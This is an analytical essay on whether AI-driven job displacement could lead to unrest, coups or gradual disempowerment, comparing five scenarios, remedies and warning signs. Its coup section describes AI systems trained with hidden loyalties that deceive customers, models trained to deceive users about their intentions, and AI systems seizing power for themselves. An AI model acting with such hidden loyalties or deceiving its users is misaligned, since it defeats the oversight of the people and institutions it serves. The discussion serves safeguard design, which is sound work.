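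Changes in reporting can also create a false trend. After the attack on Altman's home, journalists had more reason to look for an anti-AI motive behind a broken window that they might previously have ignored. To correct for this, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an anti-AI attack and apply the same rule to earlier years. General registers such as ACLED, which records political violence and protests around the world, would be a useful starting point. Researchers would also need to count peaceful protests, because ten attacks alongside 10,000 protests would suggest something different from ten alongside 100.

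The kind of attack matters as well as the number. One attack by workers on an employer that had replaced them with AI would be more relevant to fears of a mass revolt than several more on famous executives, especially if the workers' neighbours refused to help the police.

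## Scenarios and the conditions that would tip them into violence

Anyone who writes a scenario in which job losses lead to violence has to decide who gives the order to shoot, whether the soldiers obey, and why the crowd didn't wait for the next election. Answering questions like these is a way to check whether the scenario is coherent.

A scenario can't show how likely its events are. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. Job-loss figures, for instance, can't show whether an army would fire on the people who lost their jobs.

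In January 2026 Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might spread "too fast for society". He imagined driverless vehicles replacing two million American truck drivers at once, with people who had earned $150,000 a year able to find only jobs that paid $25,000. He predicted "civil unrest" unless companies phased the technology in, according to Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’*.

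Dimon expects JPMorgan to have fewer employees within five years, so his view on job cuts is useful evidence, but he has no similar expertise on riots. His pay figure is also far too high for most drivers, since the median American heavy-truck driver earned about $57,000 in 2024. A fall to $25,000 would still be severe, but replacing all the lost pay of two million people would cost about $64 billion a year, roughly 0.2% of American output, which the government could afford. The scenario therefore leads to unrest only if the government refuses to pay or can't get the money to people in time. Dimon expected unrest only if governments and companies failed to protect displaced workers, and he agreed with his interviewer that earlier American help for workers hurt by trade had been "incredibly poorly done".

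### Coups that need no human supporters

An AI-enabled coup could skip most of the chain, because a small group might seize power without mass unemployment or public anger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in established democracies. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most try to join the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that they have already won, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can succeed if the rest can't tell what their comrades think. In a mature democracy, soldiers' preference for the winning side protects the government, because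 each soldier expects the others to uphold the constitution.

Davidson also describes a slower kind of coup, in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop him. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example. Democracies have resisted these coups less well than military ones, but the leader still needs thousands of officials to carry out his orders.

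A plot that needs many supporters is also hard to keep secret. If a plot requires 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If it requires only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%.

Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief could argue that military AI should simply follow his instructions. In a crisis, the army might start using AI before anyone had decided how the AI should treat an unlawful order.

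AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might instruct the company's systems to train later versions that served him while appearing to serve the customer. If an army bought those versions, he would have influence over it without its generals knowing. Researchers can already train models to deceive users about the models' intentions, although this deception is still basic and easy to detect.

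The last danger is that a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build them, and those companies may need few staff once AI does most of the research. A handful of executives or officials could then have much better help with strategy, persuasion and hacking than everyone trying to stop them.

Job displacement is a secondary factor in this account. Forethought cites research linking social upheaval to coups, and expects job losses to add to the upheaval. Automation would also weaken resistance after a coup. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where soldiers seized power but gave it back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. A ruler whose economy ran on AI would depend much less on the public's cooperation.

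Forethought recommends three kinds of safeguard. Developers and governments would set rules, for example that AI must obey the law and that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup. Independent auditors with access to the models and their training data would look for hidden loyalties. Several groups would have access to the most capable AI, so that nobody could get far ahead of the people meant to check them.

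A leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be able to remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but argues that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable obstacles would prevent some attempts. AI that obeys the law also helps less when a president and a supreme court disagree about what the law is. Forethought hopes that suppliers' terms of service will restrain governments, which can't change those terms on their own. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department weakens that hope, because a competitor was ready to take Anthropic's place.

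Critics also warn that a president who fears an AI company's leaders will seize power may put his own allies in charge of the company, which would look like a precaution but increase the danger. They add that hackers could get around rules designed to restrain a trusted official by impersonating that official. Some worry more about AI systems taking power for themselves, and want to be sure that measures against human plotters don't make that more likely. Auditing AI systems for hidden goals should help with both dangers, but sharing capable AI widely could give more people the means to cause harm.

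The account is more convincing about what automated armies would make possible than about whether countries will build them. It assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. No army was close to having such robots at the end of 2026.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. On this account, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. AI that did most human work would end that dependence and then weaken people's ability to steer.

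In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and about 70% is consumer spending. Most companies therefore have to sell things working people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to change this. Companies that insisted on having humans make decisions would lose business to companies that let AI make them faster. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up their own replacement.

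The change could be hard to notice while the economy was growing. Suppose output grew tenfold while the share reaching ordinary households fell from 60% to 10%. Households would be two thirds richer, but their spending would direct only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If housing and electricity then cost five times as much, households would struggle to pay for them despite their higher incomes.

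Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture and government. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. A critic of the paper praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. States have depended on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and extended schooling and political rights partly for that reason. The Intelligence Curse makes a similar argument about taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues place more emphasis on how losses in one area cause losses in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

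*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part of this scenario to three steps: employers widely adopt capable AI, people lose paid work, and those people can no longer afford to live. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in this sequence, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. A state that no longer needed its citizens might not provide that protection.

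A reader commenting on the version of *Gradual Disempowerment* posted on the web forum LessWrong asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Without rates or thresholds, people could disagree indefinitely about whether disempowerment had begun.

Other critics doubt that people would lose out if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. Voters could ask an AI adviser how a proposed law would affect them. People could also own shares in AI firms, and states could tax the firms' profits. Defenders of the argument reply that companies and ministries deploy most AI, so a reliable system would serve an institution whose interests may differ from the public's. Shares and taxes are a better answer, but they help only people who own shares or live in a country that can collect the tax.

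*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* says that people who work on making AI do what its developers intend often want to leave the problem to future AI systems. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this may be too late, because some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. A company or government that already knows it will come out ahead has little reason to sign such an agreement.

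People would probably also resist all this. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only the reactions that make matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. He thinks AI could create two hostile blocs, people whose jobs and businesses depend on it and people it has displaced, unless governments redistribute income or protect some roles. Displaced professionals may also be better at organising than earlier workers replaced by machines. He expects outcomes to differ by country, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers and China's government has tighter control over AI and public debate.

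Jedlička's main proposal is that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". The attacks of 2026, which came before any mass job losses, fit this idea. He is probably right that people would resist, but they might not win. Troops defeated the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who are among his examples. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička reads them, assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. In general, it is not safe to assume either that a revolt would succeed or that it would fail, because much depends on whether the police and soldiers are still human when it happens.

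### Five possible paths

The scenarios compared here combine theories, historical cases and statistics on both risks. They are not published forecasts, and nobody can reliably estimate their probabilities. The scenarios differ mainly in whether people can get redress in time and in who would have to use force against them.

| Path | Redress | Who would use force for the state | Likely violence |
|---|---|---|---|
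| Slow displacement with working elections | Available | Human police | Lone attacks and small clashes, with few deaths |
| Fast displacement, uncaptured state | Available but perhaps late | Human police, sometimes soldiers | Strikes and riots, with up to dozens of deaths |
| Fast displacement, captured state, human forces | Mostly blocked | Police and soldiers who may refuse | Riots, shootings and perhaps insurgency, with hundreds of deaths or many more |
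| Capture after the state automates its forces | Blocked | Machines | Arrests and scattered killings, with little open fighting |
| Seizure that splits the armed forces | Suspended | Rival units, some of them automated | Anything from a bloodless failure to civil war |

In a scenario of **slow displacement with working elections**, companies hire slightly fewer people each year for two or three decades. Voters punish governments that ignore them, and parties compete to offer wage insurance, earlier pensions or taxes on AI profits. Some voters turn to radical parties, and a few people attack executives or data centres. Most of the job losses resemble the decline of farm work in twentieth-century America, except that there may be fewer new jobs for the next generation.

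The step most likely to fail is keeping relief in line with the losses, because each year's losses might be too small to force a response while the owners of AI gain influence. After twenty years, people might still have their votes but no longer be able to exert pressure by striking. The country could then drift into the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

**Rapid job loss without government capture.** Suppose a fifth of all jobs disappear within three years. Income-tax revenue falls just as millions of people claim benefits. Strikes and demonstrations spread, and riots break out in some cities, especially if the government cuts spending. Such riots can be deadly, as in Los Angeles in 1992, when more than 60 people died after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a Black motorist. But the violence is unlikely to last if people can see that help is coming or that they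 can soon vote the government out.

Relief is again the weakest step, this time because it has to arrive so quickly. American unemployment rose from about 4% in March 2020 to nearly 15% in April, and Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law before the worst figures appeared. Many people still waited weeks or months for benefits because state offices were overloaded. Congress had borrowed the money, expecting most people to return to work. If workers were displaced permanently, relief would have to be funded by permanent taxes, and the owners of AI would have the most to lose from them.

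In one scenario, AI displaces workers quickly, and the government that AI firms have captured still needs human police and soldiers. Firms and their allies in office block taxes on AI profits and let benefits run out. They also protect themselves from voters, for instance by postponing an election or ignoring a court. Protests grow quickly because millions of people lost their jobs at about the same time and can see who refused to help them. The government orders the police, and then the army, to clear the streets.

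Soldiers with unemployed relatives in the crowd may not obey orders to suppress protests. In Tunisia, the army did not save the president when mass protests reached the capital in January 2011, and he fled within a month of the uprising's start. About 300 people died in the uprising. In Syria that year, most units obeyed, but some soldiers deserted with their weapons, and the civil war that followed killed hundreds of thousands. Neither uprising was about automation, and Syria was much poorer and more divided by religion than the countries where AI firms are based. The American coalfield wars stayed small partly because the miners did not see the federal army as a company force. On this path, there might be no armed force that both sides trust.

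Capture on this scale is the step most likely to fail. Blocking a safety rule is much easier than denying an income to a fifth of the electorate, and AI firms lost several of the competitive races they spent money on in 2026. The elite could also split, because banks and retailers would lose borrowers and customers when people lost their wages.

**Capture after the state automates its forces.** The government refuses relief as before, but the protests never grow large. Officials use software to identify likely organisers from their messages and movements, then stop their benefits. Drones break up the few crowds that gather, so there are no soldiers whose conscience protesters could appeal to.

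Complete automation is the step most likely to fail. Machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the people who provide these could refuse or commit sabotage. Rulers might also overestimate how far they had automated and discover during a revolt that their forces still depended on people.

**A seizure that splits the armed forces.** A president, a general or the head of an AI company tries to take power while only some of the armed forces are automated or loyal. Disorder over job losses may give the plotters an excuse, but they don't need it. In Spain in 1936, a military rising won over only part of the army, and the civil war that followed killed several hundred thousand people. In 1981, armed Spanish officers held the parliament hostage overnight, but the king went on television and ordered the army to support the constitution, and the attempt collapsed without a death.

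AI could make such a split last longer. Human soldiers who think they are losing tend to change sides, which keeps many coups short, but machines would keep fighting for whoever controlled them. AI could also prevent a split. Davidson suggests that a plotter might succeed with only 10% of the military AI if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Other countries might also intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project, perhaps by attacking its data centres, if the project threatens to give that rival complete dominance. They could see a coup in the country with the most capable AI as such a threat.

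Organised resistance is the step most likely to fail here. Each commander would have to risk death before knowing whether anyone else would join him, so the forces might never split.

### Where open conflict is most likely

Open conflict is most likely when a captured state still relies on human forces, or when a seizure of power divides those forces. In both cases, each side has weapons or can hope to win over people who do, and neither can be sure who would prevail. The revolution constraint also supports this conclusion, because people who have lost a great deal are more likely to gain from a revolt that might succeed.

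A captured state that is still automating its police also faces the commitment problem, but with a deadline. People have a reason to revolt before automation makes revolt hopeless, and the rulers may hurry to automate because they expect a revolt. This makes the period of partial automation more dangerous than the years before or after it.

Once the state has fully automated its forces, repression may be so easy and revolt so hopeless that almost nobody fights, but people could still die in large numbers. In 2010, Equatorial Guinea and Oman, two autocracies with similar resource incomes, had young-child death rates that differed by 100 per thousand births. In a country with 100,000 births a year, that gap would mean 10,000 more deaths a year, which is ten times the usual threshold for a war. None of these deaths would appear in a conflict register.

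Such a regime could also last much longer than a war. Past dictators have had to fear strikes, mutinies and betrayal by their own guards. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. If they are right, the quiet outcome would be worse than many civil wars, because the population would have no way to end the regime.

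### Remedies and the steps they interrupt

Income support keeps job loss from turning into grievance. Dimon proposed retraining, wage support, help with moving, and incentives for companies to introduce AI more slowly. A slower pace gives people time to retire or change jobs, but competition discourages it. Dimon said a company that ignored AI would "lose", so companies are unlikely to keep delaying voluntarily unless rules bind their competitors too.

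Support for permanently displaced workers also needs funding that doesn't shrink as they lose their jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which either people or AI direct the machines that do physical work. In this model, workers keep a stable share of income while AI only assists people. Once AI can do all the essential thinking alone, the supply of computers and robots limits output, and nearly all income eventually goes to the people who own them.

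Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and pays 60% of it in wages. A 25% tax on wages raises $15 billion. If AI doubles output but reduces the wage share to 20%, the same tax raises only $10 billion, while a 25% tax on capital income raises $40 billion. A basic income funded by the wage tax would therefore shrink as the country grew richer. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income should be funded by taxes on capital income and rise with that income.

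They also favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the assets. Ownership is currently very unequal, and they cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. However, giving away shares in the leading AI firms would give people little at the firms' 2026 values. A tenth of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $275 billion, or about $800 for each American, and a 4% return would pay each person $32 a year. The policy would make a difference only if it covered far more of the economy or these firms grew enormously.

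The main weakness of both policies is that a captured state could refuse to adopt them or later withdraw them. Countries without AI firms have a further problem, which Growiec and colleagues include in their model. If foreigners own the machines, much of the income leaves the country, and the government may have little left to tax.

Using several suppliers for the state's AI keeps dependence from becoming capture, because no single company can threaten to stop an essential service. It also makes hidden loyalties less dangerous, since a plotter would have to compromise several companies' systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse would go further, spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many groups. But the suppliers may not be independent. They might all use one company's models to write their software and so share its flaws, or one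 model might be so far ahead that the army wanted nothing else.

Limits on automated force mean that a government still needs people to carry out repression, and those people can refuse. A law could require several senior officials to approve any use of military AI inside the country, and could ban machines from policing protests without human officers present. These rules would also make a coup harder, because one leader could not command enough force alone. The main weakness of such limits is military competition. Hendrycks and colleagues want armies to adopt AI weapons to remain strong while keeping meaningful human control over them, but a general who fears losing a war may see every human approval as a dangerous delay. Human control also doesn't guarantee that repression will fail, because soldiers have often obeyed orders to shoot civilians.

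Protected elections and courts help keep unanswered grievances from turning into violence. Paper ballots let officials recount a disputed vote, election offices with secure funding are harder to pressure, and judges who can't be dismissed are freer to rule against the government. These protections also help against a leader who removes checks on his power one at a time. But courts and election offices have no army and depend on officials to carry out their decisions, so replacing those officials with AI that obeyed only the president would make the protections much less effective. Elections may also be too slow if millions of people lose their jobs between one vote and the next.

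### Signs of which path is under way

Observers could better tell these paths apart by watching how governments respond to losses and who still has to agree before they can use force. Unemployment levels and the number of attacks would not be enough on their own.

| Path | Signs that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Slow displacement with working elections | Taxes on capital and support for workers rise as the wage share falls, and losing parties leave office |
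| Fast displacement, uncaptured state | Job losses rise within months, emergency help passes but arrives late, and protests subside once people are paid |
| Fast displacement, captured state, human forces | AI firms receive public money while benefits expire, officials ignore courts or delay elections, and police officers resign or refuse orders |
| Capture after the state automates its forces | Police and army staff shrink as surveillance grows, benefits depend on political behaviour, and leaders remove requirements for human approval |
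| Seizure that splits the armed forces | Leaders replace commanders with loyalists, some units or AI systems answer directly to one person, and forces receive conflicting orders |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. An army may shrink because fewer young people want to join, and a president may replace an incompetent general. Several signs together would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the government also stopped auditors or journalists from checking how it used AI.

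A fall in protests could mean that people have received help or that they are too frightened to complain. To tell the difference, observers could check whether incomes have recovered, whether known organisers are still free, and whether government critics still receive their benefits.
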